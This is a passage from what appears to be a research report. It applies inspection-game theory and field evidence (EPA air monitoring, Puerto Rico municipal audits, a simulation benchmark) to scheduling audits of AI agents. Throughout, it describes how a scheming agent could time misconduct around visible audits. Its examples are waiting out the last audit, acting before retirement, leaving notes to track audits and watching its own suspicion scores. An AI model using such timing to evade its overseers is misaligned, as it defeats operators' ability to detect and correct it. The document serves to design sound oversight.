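In a uniform draw, each of the 220 possible sets of three months is equally likely. An agent that sees the audits can wait for the third and violate in the following month. This fails only if the third audit falls in December, which has a probability of 3/12. The agent then never acts and gains nothing, so waiting has an expected gain of 0.75. If it instead violated in January, it would succeed with a probability of 0.75 and lose 1 with a probability of 0.25, for an expected gain of 0.5. Waiting remains better throughout the year because, with *m* audits left in *n* months, it gains 1 − *m*/*n* on average, while acting immediately gains *b* × *m*/*n* less, where *b* is the loss if caught.

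For the third schedule, *s*(12, 3) = 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 and C(11, 3) = 165, so the expected gain is 165/299. The probability of an audit in January is *s*(11, 2)/299 = (1 + 11 + 55)/299 = 67/299, or about 0.22. An agent that violates in January succeeds with probability 232/299 and loses 1 with probability 67/299, so its expected gain is again 165/299.

If the audits stay hidden, the agent learns nothing by waiting. Under the uniform draw, each month has a 25% chance of being audited, so the agent gains 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average whichever month it chooses. The operator can't do better with any other odds, because an agent that picks its month at random gains 0.5 on average against any three dates.

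The third schedule looks complicated, but the operator can run it as a lottery with 299 tickets, each marked with three months. The formula implies the following numbers of tickets:

- one for each of the 165 sets without December;
- two for each of the 45 sets with December but not November;
- four for each of the nine sets with November and December but not October;
- eight for the set of October, November and December.

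January appears on 67 of the tickets. The operator can draw one ticket at the start of the year and keep it secret, and the odds in each later month will match the formula.

### Why the operator has to hold audits back

Three audits in twelve months average out to a 25% chance of an audit each month, but the lottery gives each month from January to September only a 22.4% chance. The chance then rises to 23.7% in October, 29.8% in November and 44.8% in December.

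An audit in January protects that month, but it also means the operator runs out of audits sooner. Under the uniform draw, an agent that sees audits expects 0.5 from violating in January and 0.75 from waiting, so January has more protection than it needs and the end of the year has too little. Moving some audits towards December lowers the expected value of waiting and raises that of violating early, until both are 0.55.

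The odds also depend on earlier audits. If the operator audits in January, the chance of an audit in February drops to 16%. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 24% and keeps rising until the operator uses the first of its three audits.

If the agent has nothing to lose, so that *b* = 0, the auditor does not need to hold any inspections back. Every term of *s*(*n*, *m*) except the last is zero, so the sum is C(*n*, *m*). The probability of an inspection now is C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/C(*n*, *m*), which simplifies to *m*/*n*, or 3/12 in the example. All 220 sets of three months are equally likely, and the agent's expected payoff is 0.75 whether it acts at once or waits.

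The more the agent has to lose, the later the audits should come:

| Loss if caught (*b*) | Chance of an audit in January | Chance of an audit in December | Agent's gain, best visible schedule | Agent's gain, hidden uniform schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 22% | 45% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 18% | 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10 | 9% | 95% | 0.05 | 0 |

An agent with a lot to lose won't misbehave if there is even a small chance of an audit, so the operator can keep most of its audits in reserve. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, connect this to the maxim "The threat is more powerful than the execution". Once an inspector has used the only inspection, the other side can do as it likes.

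For a tax cheat, *b* is roughly the fine and the disgrace divided by the money saved, but nobody knows what *b* is for an AI, or whether the idea applies at all. This uncertainty matters little if *b* is small, since January's share only falls from 25% to 22% as *b* goes from 0 to 1. It matters a great deal if *b* might be 10, because the best schedule then leaves the early months almost unaudited. If an operator follows that schedule and *b* is actually low, the agent has most of the year to misbehave with little risk of being caught.

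### The safe window after the last audit

With a fixed number of visible audits, the agent has a safe window after the last one, unless the last one falls in December. The window's average length in months is the sum, over all the months, of the probability that all three audits have already happened. That average is 2.25 months for the uniform draw and 1.66 months, or about seven weeks, for the lottery with 299 tickets, which is the best schedule.

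The operator can shorten the window by dividing its auditing time into smaller pieces. Suppose it replaces the three month-long audits with 13 week-long ones, which still cover a quarter of the year. With *b* = 1, the formula gives an expected gain of 0.52 for an agent that sees the audits, close to the 0.5 it would get if they were hidden. The average window shrinks to less than two weeks. Each audit gets about 77 hours, so the auditors can spend as much time on each action as before. But they are less likely to recognise a violation that the agent spreads over several weeks, and 13 audits take more preparation than three.

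The operator could also let chance decide how many audits there will be, by auditing each month with a probability of 25% regardless of what happened in earlier months. There is then no last audit for the agent to wait for. Seeing the audits doesn't help it, and its expected gain is 0.5. Von Stengel suggests something similar for treaties, which could specify an overall frequency of inspections and a public randomising device instead of a fixed number of inspections.

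Random draws can call for more audits than the budget covers. Twelve separate draws at 25% produce three audits on average, but there is a 35% chance of four or more and a 3% chance of none. An operator with exactly 1,000 hours doesn't have enough for a fourth audit of 333 hours. If it stops after the third, and the agent knows that it will, the agent again has a period in which it knows it won't be audited. To avoid this, the operator would have to make the audits smaller or hold part of the budget in reserve.

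Keeping the size of the audit budget secret may also help. The standard game assumes that the violator knows the number of inspections. An agent that has counted three audits but doesn't know whether the budget allows a fourth cannot be sure that auditing has ended. However, budgets appear in planning documents and emails as often as dates do, and the agent may be able to read them there.

### Committing to the random schedule

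So far the operator has gained whatever the agent loses, so catching a violation counts as a success. Treaty inspectors would prefer the other side not to violate at all, because a caught violation means that the treaty has failed to prevent one. In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler worked out what an inspector with this preference gains by committing to a random schedule in advance, and von Stengel extended the result to several violations.

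The inspector uses the same probabilities as before, but decides each time with a roulette wheel or similar device whose odds the other side can verify. At those odds, the violator gains as much by waiting as by violating. If the inspector raises the chance of an inspection very slightly, waiting becomes better. The violator therefore acts legally as long as inspections remain, and violates only if they run out before the final period.

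This arrangement fails without the commitment. An operator that expected good behaviour would be tempted to save its audit for later, and an agent that foresaw this would break the rules. Both sides therefore randomise every month, and some violations happen while the operator still has audits left.

Suppose the operator loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one. Without commitment, the agent violates in January with a probability of about 9%, and the operator's expected loss over the year is 0.87. With commitment, that loss falls to 0.55. The agent's expected gain is 0.55 in both cases, so commitment helps the operator without hurting the agent. It does this by preventing violations that the auditors would catch, which benefit neither side.

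An operator will find it harder to convince an AI than a government that it is committed to random audit dates, because a government can send someone to watch the draw. An AI has to rely on what it has read or been told, and a model that has been through many tests has reason to doubt such statements. The operator can make its promise more credible by drawing the dates in January, depositing them with an outside party, and having that party check in December that the audits took place. This also protects the schedule from the operator's own staff, who will be tempted to postpone audits when they are busy.

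Committing to a schedule has a serious disadvantage if the operator wants to find out whether its model is honest. A scheming model that responds to the schedule as the theory predicts will pass all three audits and misbehave only afterwards, if it gets the chance. Its clean record is then no evidence of honesty, as with the strategic agency in Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's study.

### What hiding the audits is worth

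Avenhaus and Krieger prove that a violator with something to lose gains more if it can react to inspections than if it must fix its plans at the start, for any number of periods and inspections. With two months, one audit and *b* = 1, the agent's expected gain is 1/3 if it can see the audit and zero if it can't.

In the twelve-month example the difference is only 0.05, because the operator can adjust its schedule for an agent that watches. The operator does much worse if it draws audit dates uniformly at random, believing the audits are hidden, when the agent can see them. The agent's expected gain then rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

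The lottery with 299 tickets protects the operator against this mistake. An agent that sees nothing and knows only the odds will violate in one of the first nine months, when the risk is lowest at 22.4%. Its expected gain is 0.55, the same as for an agent that sees every audit. Compared with the uniform draw, the lottery raises the operator's expected loss by 0.05 if the audits are hidden and lowers it by 0.20 if they aren't. The lottery is the better choice if the operator thinks there is more than about a 21% chance that the agent can see the audits.

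These comparisons measure the agent's gain, which is not quite the same as the operator's harm. With *b* = 1 and hidden audits, the agent always violates and succeeds 75% of the time. With visible audits and a committed operator, it waits and gets an opportunity only 55% of the time. Hiding the audits thus leads to more successful violations, but also to a 25% chance of catching the agent. If a successful violation does the operator 1 unit of harm, hiding is better only when catching the agent is worth at least 0.79 units.

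Catching a scheming model could easily be worth that much, since the operator can withdraw it before it does anything worse and can warn other users. The benefit is smaller for an agent that only cuts corners, and an operator might reasonably prefer audits that such an agent can see. The conflict disappears when the agent has more to lose. At a *b* of 3 or more, a hidden uniform schedule leaves the agent nothing to gain by violating. The best visible schedule still leaves it a small gain, 0.30 at a *b* of 3 and 0.05 at a *b* of 10.

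Hiding an audit should be easier with an AI than with a weapons plant, where inspectors have to arrive at the gate. An auditor who reads copies of the logs on a separate system does nothing the agent could observe. Many agents also start each task with no memory of the last one, so they cannot keep a count across tasks by themselves.

Audits still leave traces. Auditors ask the agent's human colleagues about odd transactions, someone corrects an instruction the week after, and a report appears in a folder the agent can search. An agent that can write files can leave notes about them for its later sessions. Hiding these traces takes discipline, such as keeping the auditors' correspondence off any system the agent can reach and delaying minor corrections so that they don't reveal the date of an audit. An operator that isn't confident it can do this should assume that the agent can detect the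 audits.

### How well the game fits an AI deployment

The least realistic assumption is that an audit always catches a violation in the month it covers. In the example, the auditors have about 14 seconds for each action in an audited month, so they will miss a lot. Avenhaus and Krieger solve the game for inspections that sometimes miss violations. With *b* = 1 and auditors who miss 20% of violations, the best visible schedule has a 23% chance of an audit in January, and the agent's expected gain rises from 0.55 to 0.62. Hidden audits would limit it to 0.60.

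Once the auditors miss more than half of all violations, an agent that violates during an audit is more likely to succeed than to fail, so it will violate at some point whatever the operator does. The operator should then draw its dates uniformly, and holding audits back or hiding them makes no difference. If the auditors miss 70%, for example, the agent's expected gain is 0.85 whether the audits are visible or hidden. The turning point is a miss rate of *b*/(1 + *b*), which rises with *b*. With a *b* of 9, the auditors could miss up to 90% of violations before the timing stopped mattering.

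Below that level of competence, the agent's expected gain depends only on the number of audits multiplied by the share of violations each one catches. Two audits that each catch 45% of violations work as well as three that each catch 30%. An operator in this position would do better to improve its auditors' ability to recognise violations than to refine its schedule.

The game also uses a month as its unit of time, although a violation may do its harm much faster. In nuclear safeguards, inspectors work with the time a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon parts. Avenhaus and Krieger give a range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. An inspection after that time counts as a failure.

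The deadline for stopping harm by an AI agent can be minutes. If it is an hour, the year has 8,760 periods, and 1,000 hours of live supervision cover 11% of them. Even if one person could follow everything the agent did in an hour and always recognised a violation, an agent with *b* = 1 would expect to gain 0.77.

Neither side really knows how many periods there will be. Operators extend deployments, cancel them and switch to newer models, so a model that waited for the last audit of the year might no longer be in service by then. This uncertainty should make a scheming model act earlier, while the operator still has audits left. But a model that expects its successor to share its aims might still be willing to wait. Replacement also creates new end dates. If the model learns that the operator will retire it on Friday and has no audit planned before then, it can misbehave safely for the rest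 of the week.

In von Stengel's general game, the violator may strike up to *k* times, at most once per period, and the game ends when the inspector catches it. The best inspection probabilities don't depend on *k*, so the operator doesn't need to know how many violations the agent intends or whether it has already got away with any. With three audits in twelve months and *b* = 1, the agent's expected gain is 0.55 for one intended violation, 0.95 for two and 1.66 if it strikes as often as it can, but the operator should use the same lottery with 299 tickets in every case.

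This result holds only if the loss from being caught is proportional to what the violation would have gained. Von Stengel proves that the inspection probabilities depend on *k* under any other penalty. The condition probably fails for an AI, because if the operator withdraws any agent it catches, the agent loses about the same whether it copied one file or a whole database.

The assumption that the game ends when the auditors catch the agent matters even more. Ferguson and Melolidakis study a case in which the game continues. A company has a truckload of toxic waste every day. It can dispose of each load legally at a cost of *q*, or dump it in the river and lose 1 if the inspector is watching. After a loss, it carries on the next day. The inspector should then watch with probability *q* every day until the inspections run out, however many days remain. With 20 days, one inspection and a *q*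 of 1/2, the inspector has a 1/2 chance of using the only inspection on the first day.

An operator that corrects an agent after each finding and puts it back to work is in a similar position. With three audits and a *q* of 1/2, it would audit in January with 50% probability and would usually have used all its audits by about midyear. Under the same theory, an operator should therefore hold audits back when one finding ends the deployment and use them early when it doesn't. Before drawing any dates, the operator should decide what it will do with an agent it catches.

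Finally, the theory assumes a violator that knows the odds, calculates correctly and has something to gain or lose. No one has yet shown that language models plan a year ahead in this way, and people and companies do not always respond to inspections as the theory predicts. Documented uses of the game are rare even in its original fields. Avenhaus and Krieger report that inspection games have influenced nuclear safeguards, but they found no published example of a customs service using the models developed for catching smugglers. The exact probabilities, such as 67/299, are therefore less useful to an operator than the general strategy they support. If an agent can count visible audits and would lose its position after one finding, the operator should keep an audit in reserve for as long as possible.

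## What inspected parties do when they know the schedule

The inspection game assumes a violator that knows the schedule and times its violations around it. It is hard to find out whether real organisations do this, because usually nobody measures what happens while the inspectors are away. Air pollution in the United States is an exception, because satellites pass over every day, whether or not the official ground monitors are running.

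### Air monitors that ran one day in six

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much fine-particle pollution outdoor air may contain. State and local governments run the monitors, and the EPA uses the readings to decide whether each county complies. In a county that doesn't, factories face stricter permits and the EPA can block highway grants.

Particle monitors need a lot of manual work, such as collecting filters and analysing them in a laboratory. The EPA estimated the yearly cost at about $41,000 for a site that runs every day and $21,000 for one that runs every sixth day. It let many sites use the cheaper schedule, and at the end of each year it published the next year's monitoring dates.

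*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) compared satellite readings on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution averaged 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. It stayed level through the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth. Weather and business don't run on a six-day cycle, so the difference probably comes from the monitoring schedule. The gap is only a rough guide to what people breathed, because the satellite takes one snapshot each morning and measures the whole column of air above a site.

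Zou checked the result in places where nobody had a reason to pay attention to the monitoring schedule. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the same six-day schedule but had no legal limit attached to their readings.

The most convincing check uses 490 monitoring sites that closed. The EPA's calendar still applied to the rest of the country, so Zou knew which days each closed site would have run. While the sites operated, pollution around them was about 2.1% higher on unmonitored days. After they closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than moving them to other days.

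The same distinction applies to an AI agent. Known audit dates reduce the total number of violations if the agent skips violations when it expects an audit, but not if it only postpones them.

The 1.6% average also hides wide variation: the gap exceeded 7% when a county's particle level had been above the annual limit the previous month, and there was almost no gap when the air had recently been clean. The response therefore appeared mainly when a bad reading would have had serious consequences.

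### Who was responding

Individual factories are unlikely to have produced this pattern alone. They don't usually see last month's readings, and in a region with many polluters no single plant has much effect on whether the county passes. Zou suspects that local governments helped coordinate the reductions, and found some evidence of this in their public pollution warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. A city was about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day than on other days. About 100 of the 6,232 warnings between 2004 and 2013 seem to have been due to the monitoring calendar.

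Counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which pollute heavily and often run below full capacity, were also more likely to have large gaps. A plant with spare capacity can slow down for a day more easily than a power station can.

An operator should expect something similar from its own employees. If a department's managers know that the auditors will examine March, they may check the agent's work more carefully that month or give it fewer risky tasks. The audit would then make the agent look safer than it is in other months, even if the agent had no information about the schedule.

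### What the EPA's inspectors found in 2025

Zou's results suggest that more frequent monitoring might solve the problem. Around monitoring sites that ran every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, though Zou found a response at some of these sites that were far from any daily monitor.

Later evidence is less reassuring. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covers 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. Around sites that ran every third day, pollution was about 9% higher when the monitor was off. Around sites meant to run daily, it was about 4% higher during interruptions. Results for sites that ran every sixth day, where Zou had found the gap, were inconclusive.

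The two studies cover different years, but their methods probably explain part of the disagreement. The Inspector General's staff compared days with the monitor on and off without adjusting for weather or season or excluding wildfires. Their pollution estimates also came from a model that partly used ground monitor readings, so the comparison was less independent than Zou's. They warn that such limitations may make their estimates inaccurate. Zou's figures are the better guide to the size of the effect.

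A second analysis in the report looked at each site separately. Of 423 sites monitored intermittently, 151 had significantly worse air when the monitor was off, and only 17 had significantly better air. Among 609 sites monitored daily, the numbers were 22 and 24, showing no tendency in either direction. The EPA Office of Inspector General stressed that these results did not prove malicious behaviour at any particular site. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share them with the inspectors.

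The EPA nevertheless stopped posting the calendar publicly in December 2024. It now sends the dates to state, local and tribal agencies and to others that need them. This makes the schedule harder for a factory to find, but local governments still have the dates, and Zou's evidence suggests they were helping to time the reductions. Hiding a regular cycle also achieves less than randomising it, because anyone with an old calendar can work out future dates by counting forward six days at a time.

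The inspectors also recommended that the EPA routinely compare monitored and unmonitored days. An operator whose agent may know the audit dates can do the same. The comparison needs a measure that covers every day, such as an automated filter. If the operator in the running example audits three months drawn at random and the agent doesn't change its behavior in response to the audits, about 2,500 of the filter's 10,000 flags will fall in those months.

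Chance alone often makes the monthly flag rates in the two periods differ by 2% or 3%. A gap of 1.6% would be indistinguishable from chance, while one of 7% would show up about five times out of six. The comparison works only if the filter detects the misconduct and the agent does similar work in both periods.

### Switching off the monitor

An inspected party that controls the measuring equipment can also stop recording when it expects a bad result. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examined air monitors that were supposed to run continuously. The agencies that operate them are usually allowed to miss up to 25% of the scheduled readings each quarter. In many states the same agencies forecast pollution, so they know in advance which days are likely to be bad.

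The study began with a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013, lane closures at the George Washington Bridge, which later turned out to be political revenge, caused days of traffic jams nearby. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest interruption in a decade, which the EPA blamed on an equipment malfunction.

Mu and colleagues looked at 21 occasions between 2007 and 2014 when Jersey City issued a pollution alert. The monitor there normally produced data on 88% of scheduled days. On the day of an alert and the day before, that rate fell by about 29 percentage points, or a third.

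They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors across the country. They repeated the analysis for each monitor with randomly chosen alert dates to see how often such a drop would occur by chance. The suspicious monitors were clustered in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor in a county that was already breaking the pollution limits was 64% more likely to look suspicious than one elsewhere in the same state.

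EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for the coming pollution. The timing alone can't rule this out, but the missing days distorted the record whatever the motive. The researchers used other data to estimate pollution at the suspicious monitors on the missing days, and found that it would have been above the level of the annual limit on 23% of those days.

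The problem does not seem widespread. In a preliminary 2022 analysis described in the Inspector General's report, the EPA's air-quality staff found that 79 of 1,343 particle monitors lost more data on high-pollution days than on other days, but they found no such tendency in the network as a whole.

AI agents' records also have gaps, as the Hugging Face attack showed. An auditor who finds a gap can use Mu and colleagues' test and check whether gaps occur more often when the agent is handling payments, passwords or other sensitive work. As in Jersey City, a higher rate would justify a closer look but would not prove intent.

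Live monitoring data can be more useful to a violator than an inspection schedule. The Inspector General's report describes a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes. According to a national news organisation, the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions and keep later readings low. Officials in Oklahoma had given one of the company's plants similar access, but withdrew it after a similar allegation. An AI agent that could see its own suspicion scores could likewise adjust its behaviour to keep them low.

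### Mayors who knew when the auditors would come

In Puerto Rico, an independent office audits the spending of the island's 78 municipalities and publishes the results. It visits them in an order set in the 1950s, so a mayor can roughly predict when the next audit will come. Because the auditors examine the whole period since their last visit, a mayor can't escape scrutiny by being corrupt only between audits. But a report published just before an election can hurt a mayor politically far more than one published just after.

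*Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) found considerably less corruption in municipalities whose audits came out before an election. But in later audits these municipalities were no less corrupt than the others, although their voters had re-elected mayors more often.

Bobonis and colleagues conclude that the audits helped voters choose politicians who respond to incentives but remain corruptible. A mayor who stayed honest for one well-timed audit gained a good reputation and could exploit it later. The strategic agency in Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's model behaves in much the same way.

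This evidence complicates the case against predictable audits. The mayors knew roughly when the auditors would come, but the audits still reduced corruption because they covered past conduct and their results came out when they mattered. The more worrying finding for an operator is that corruption returned in the next round, so a good result from a period when the mayors had a special reason to behave was a poor guide to what they did afterwards.

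### A simulation of twelve audit rounds

The field studies concern people and firms. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a simulation to study the same question in the oversight of AI systems. In it, a company reports a figure about its system to an auditor in 12 successive rounds, each representing six months. The setting is loosely based on duties under the European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act.

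The figure is a share between 0 and 1, and its true value drifts slightly from round to round. In an audited round, the auditor learns the true value and flags the report if the reported figure differs from it by more than sampling error could explain. For a report covering 1,000 cases, that margin is at most about 3 percentage points. A dishonest company in the simulation overstates the figure by 5 points, so an audit of a report that size will catch the overstatement.

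In one of its strategies, the company reports honestly in every round it knows the auditor will check and overstates the figure in all the others. When the realised schedule is public, the gap in audited rounds is exactly zero and the auditor never detects anything. This is true under all five audit policies in the benchmark, including one that draws four rounds at random and then publishes them.

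Burnat and Davidson then kept the random draw private and tested two strategies the company could use instead. A company that overstated the figure in every round was detected in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. A company that guessed which four rounds the auditor would check, and reported honestly in those, was also detected in all 30 runs, after 2.1 rounds on average.

Most of this follows from simple arithmetic. The first company fails the first audit, whenever it comes. The second escapes only if it guesses all four rounds correctly, a 1 in 495 chance. A more cautious company that overstated the figure in only one round would do much better, because four hidden audits in 12 rounds would have only a one-in-three chance of catching it. A private draw therefore protects much better against repeated misconduct than against a single act.

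Keeping the audit dates secret also didn't reduce misreporting in the simulation. A company that overstates in every round gets eight false reports past the auditor whether the dates are public or secret, because its strategy is fixed and detection has no consequences. In practice, the benefit of secret dates would depend on what the auditor does after it first catches a false report.

### Why escalation never starts

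One of the five policies schedules audits in rounds 4 and 8, counting from 0, and if either finds a gap of more than 4 points, the auditor checks every round from then on. All scheduled audit dates, under every policy, are public. The table gives the benchmark's results as the number of false reports, out of 12, that no auditor examines.

| Audit policy | Scheduled audits | Company overstates in every round | Company avoids the known audits |
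|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Every third round | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Four random rounds, published | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Two audits, then every round after a suspicious gap | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Escalation works best against a company that always overstates. The audit in round 4 reveals the gap, so the auditor checks all the remaining rounds, and only the first four false reports go unexamined.

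A company that knows the schedule is honest in rounds 4 and 8, the only rounds with scheduled audits, so the auditor finds no gap in either. Because the policy adds audits only after the auditor finds a gap, it stays at two audits for the whole period and performs worse than auditing every third round. An operator that wants to increase auditing after a bad result needs to do some audits on dates that the agent can't predict.

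The benchmark also includes a company that weakens the evidence by basing its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. This widens the auditor's margin to as much as 10 points, so the 5-point overstatement passes even when the auditor checks that round, and keeping the dates secret wouldn't help. The policy that catches this company also flags any report with too few cases, but it would flag an honest company with a small population too.

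These results all come from a simulation with invented numbers. It assigns no payoffs to either side and calculates no equilibrium, so it cannot show that a real company would choose any of these strategies or that they are the best available. Burnat and Davidson chose some of the values to make each mechanism visible. The experiment with the private draw supports the narrow conclusion that avoiding every audit requires knowing the actual dates, not just the odds.

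### How far the evidence applies to an AI model

Local officials and mayors have reasons to care about inspections, since they want highway money or another term in office. They also remember what happened last year and have staff who keep track of dates. An AI model may not have any of these motives or abilities. The studies show what can happen when an inspected party has them, but can't establish whether a model does.

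In one respect, a model might adapt to a known audit schedule more readily than a factory. Industry representatives told the EPA that it isn't economical for plants to adjust production to the monitoring calendar. An AI agent loses no production by behaving well for a day. If it had a hidden aim, the main drawback would be the delay in pursuing it.

To use a safe window deliberately, a model would have to know the date and the audit schedule, have an aim that persists between sessions, and be willing to wait.

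Most working agents can find out the date, and an operator could hardly hide it without making the agent useless for ordinary office work.

Whether an AI agent knows the audit schedule depends largely on its operator. The EPA published its calendar, but a company can keep its audit dates on systems the agent can't reach. The agent might still infer the schedule from traces of past audits. How well models can do this is unknown, because research on evaluation awareness has examined tests rather than audits.

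An aim that persists between sessions is harder to assess. A model may not need memory of earlier sessions to have one. If training has given it an aim, it starts every session with that aim and could make the same decision each time it sees the same audit schedule. The public record does not establish that any deployed model has a hidden aim of this kind. Some agents do leave material that outlasts a session, such as the posts on the German wiki, but this doesn't show that they have a lasting aim.

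Willingness to wait is the least understood factor. The polluters in Zou's study had to hold back for one day at a time. A model would have to hold back for a month under the plan with three month-long audits, and for a quarter under full front-loading. A session in an audited month would also have to give up its own chance to misbehave and leave that to later sessions, which makes sense only if the model cares more about the result than about which session achieves it.

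The closest experimental evidence is the small test of Fable 5.2, which suggests that a model can hold back in response to a cue within a single task. It is unknown whether any model would hold back for weeks if doing so gained it nothing in its current task.

The schedule is the easiest of these conditions for an operator to control. The operator cannot reliably inspect a model's aims or test how patient it is over a year, but can decide who sees the audit dates. The air-pollution studies suggest hiding the dates from the agent's human colleagues too, since they may behave differently around audits even if the agent does not.

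## Spacing audits when records are kept

In the inspection game, an agent that commits a violation in a month without an audit is never caught for it. If the operator keeps records, an audit in April can still find a violation from February. The agent then gains only a delay, and the operator has to consider how long discovery will take and whether anyone can still undo the harm by then.

An accountant can often recover money paid on a false invoice six weeks earlier, but nobody can recall a customer list that the agent has emailed to a stranger. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) uses the term *critical time* for the longest interval within which inspectors must detect a violation. The idea is also used outside arms control. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) mentions work on timely detection in environmental control, and games in which an illegal act must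 be detected before its effect is irreversible.

### One audit every 30 days

Suppose the operator in the running example has enough auditor time for one audit every 30 days on average. Each audit gets about 82 hours and has about 82,000 new actions to cover. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume for now that an audit takes no time and finds every violation since the previous audit.

The operator could audit every thirtieth day or use a *constant hazard rate*, which means the chance of an audit in the next moment is always the same, however long ago the last one was. In practice, someone could draw lots every morning, with a 1 in 30 chance of an audit that day.

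Suppose an ordinary fault begins at a random moment, for example because a supplier changes a file format and the agent starts to misread it. With fixed audits every 30 days, the fault begins on average halfway between two of them, so the operator finds it after an average of 15 days. If audits instead come at random with a constant hazard rate, still averaging one every 30 days, the average delay is 30 days. *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* (Viscolani, 1992) gives the general rule that this delay is one divided by the inspection rate.

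The random schedule is slower to catch faults because its gaps are uneven. Some last three days and others three months, and a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap because long gaps take up more of the year. For any schedule of this kind, the average delay between the start of a fault and the next audit is the average squared gap divided by twice the average gap. Equal gaps of 30 days give 900/60, or 15 days. Random gaps with a constant hazard rate and the same 30-day average have an average squared gap of 1,800, which gives 30 days.

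The comparison changes if the agent chooses its moment. Suppose it needs ten days to copy a confidential database in pieces small enough to escape notice, and starts just after a fixed audit. The next audit is 30 days away, so the operator has no chance of catching it in time. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of an audit within the ten days is

1 − e^(−10/30) ≈ 28%

whenever the agent starts.

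Viscolani similarly points out that if tax evaders knew the date of an inspection, they would start paying just before it and owe tax on only a small part of their business. Some of this evasion leaves no trace, as when an Italian shop fails to issue a receipt. Good records let auditors catch an agent that starts behaving well just before an audit, but they can't stop an agent from finishing its misconduct before the audit comes.

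An agent that starts a violation right after an audit has 30 days on average before the next one, whether audit dates are fixed or random. If the harm grows by the same amount each day, the two schedules are equally good against that agent, and fixed dates are better against ordinary faults. Random dates help when the harm has a deadline that falls before the next fixed audit.

### One hidden date in each month

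One compromise is to audit once in every 30-day month, on a secret date drawn at random. This works well if the agent cannot see the audits. An ordinary fault then goes undetected for 17.5 days on average, and the operator has at least a 31% chance of catching a ten-day violation in time, even if the agent picks the best moment to start it.

The compromise fails once the agent has seen that month's audit. If the audit comes on the 5th, the agent knows it has 25 days before another is possible. Any audit in the first 20 days of a month leaves time for a ten-day violation. The audit falls that early in two months out of three, so the agent only has to wait for such a month.

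### Average delay against a deadline

Nuclear safeguards analysts faced the same conflict when they compared ways of randomising inspection dates. None of the random schedules in two broad classes had a shorter average time to detection than periodic inspection. Periodic inspection was also best for detecting violations in time, provided there were enough inspections. When there weren't, the best strategy was to set opportunities for inspection at fixed, regular times and inspect at each one with a fixed probability.

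In the example, auditing often enough would mean an audit every ten days, but the operator can do only a third as many. It can instead decide at random every tenth day whether to audit, with a 1 in 3 chance of doing so. The table compares this schedule with the others, which also average one audit every 30 days.

| Schedule | Average delay for an ordinary fault | Chance of catching a ten-day violation that starts at random | The same chance if the agent sees past audits and picks its moment |
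|---|---|---|---|
| Every thirtieth day | 15 days | 33% | 0% |
| One hidden date in each month | 17.5 days | 33% | 0% |
| Every tenth day, with odds of 1 in 3 | 25 days | 33% | 33% |
| Constant hazard rate | 30 days | 28% | 28% |

The constant hazard rate does slightly worse than the ten-day opportunities because it sometimes places two audits within the same ten days, where the second adds nothing. But an agent that needs only nine days to do harm can start just after one opportunity and finish before the next, while a constant hazard rate still has a 26% chance of catching it. An operator that doesn't know how fast its agent could do damage has good reason to choose the constant hazard rate despite its slightly worse performance.

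For slow violations, fixed audits become the better choice. If the agent needs 45 days to complete a violation, fixed audits every 30 days always catch it in time, while random audits with a constant hazard rate, averaging one every 30 days, miss it 22% of the time.

### What the violator sees, and what the auditors miss

These comparisons assumed that audits find everything. In a nuclear plant, some interim inspections miss a diversion of nuclear material that the full stocktaking at the end of the year would reveal. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) studies a plant with two interim inspections. The operator sees each inspection when it happens and can begin a violation at the start of the year or just after an inspection. The operator gains more the longer the violation goes undetected.

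If the inspections never miss, the best dates are the ends of April and August. The violation then lasts four months whenever it starts, so the inspector gains nothing by randomising. If each interim inspection misses half of all violations, the best dates are the ends of March and June, and the violation's expected length rises to six months. A violation that starts in January has a 50% chance of lasting three months, a 25% chance of lasting six and a 25% chance of lasting the whole year, which averages six months. Starting after either inspection gives the same average. The last gap is the longest because the final stocktaking cannot miss.

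Leaving aside false alarms, inspections in the model deter the plant altogether if it would lose at least as much from being caught as it would gain over the expected delay. That delay is four months with perfect inspections and six with the weaker ones. False alarms change the best inspection dates so little that Avenhaus and Krieger think planners can ignore them.

Randomising helps again if the agent can't see the audits. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* shows that drawing the dates at random minimises the worst-case expected loss from delay. In a year with one interim audit and a thorough one at the end, the best date for an interim audit that the agent can see is the middle of the year, which gives an expected delay of six months. If the agent can't see it, the operator should draw the date from the period between January and mid-August, with later dates more likely, and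 the expected delay falls to about 4.4 months.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) draws one main lesson from such models, that the best schedule depends heavily on what the inspected party learns along the way. Here the difference is about seven weeks of undetected misconduct, which gives an AI operator a rough idea of how much effort to put into hiding the audits.

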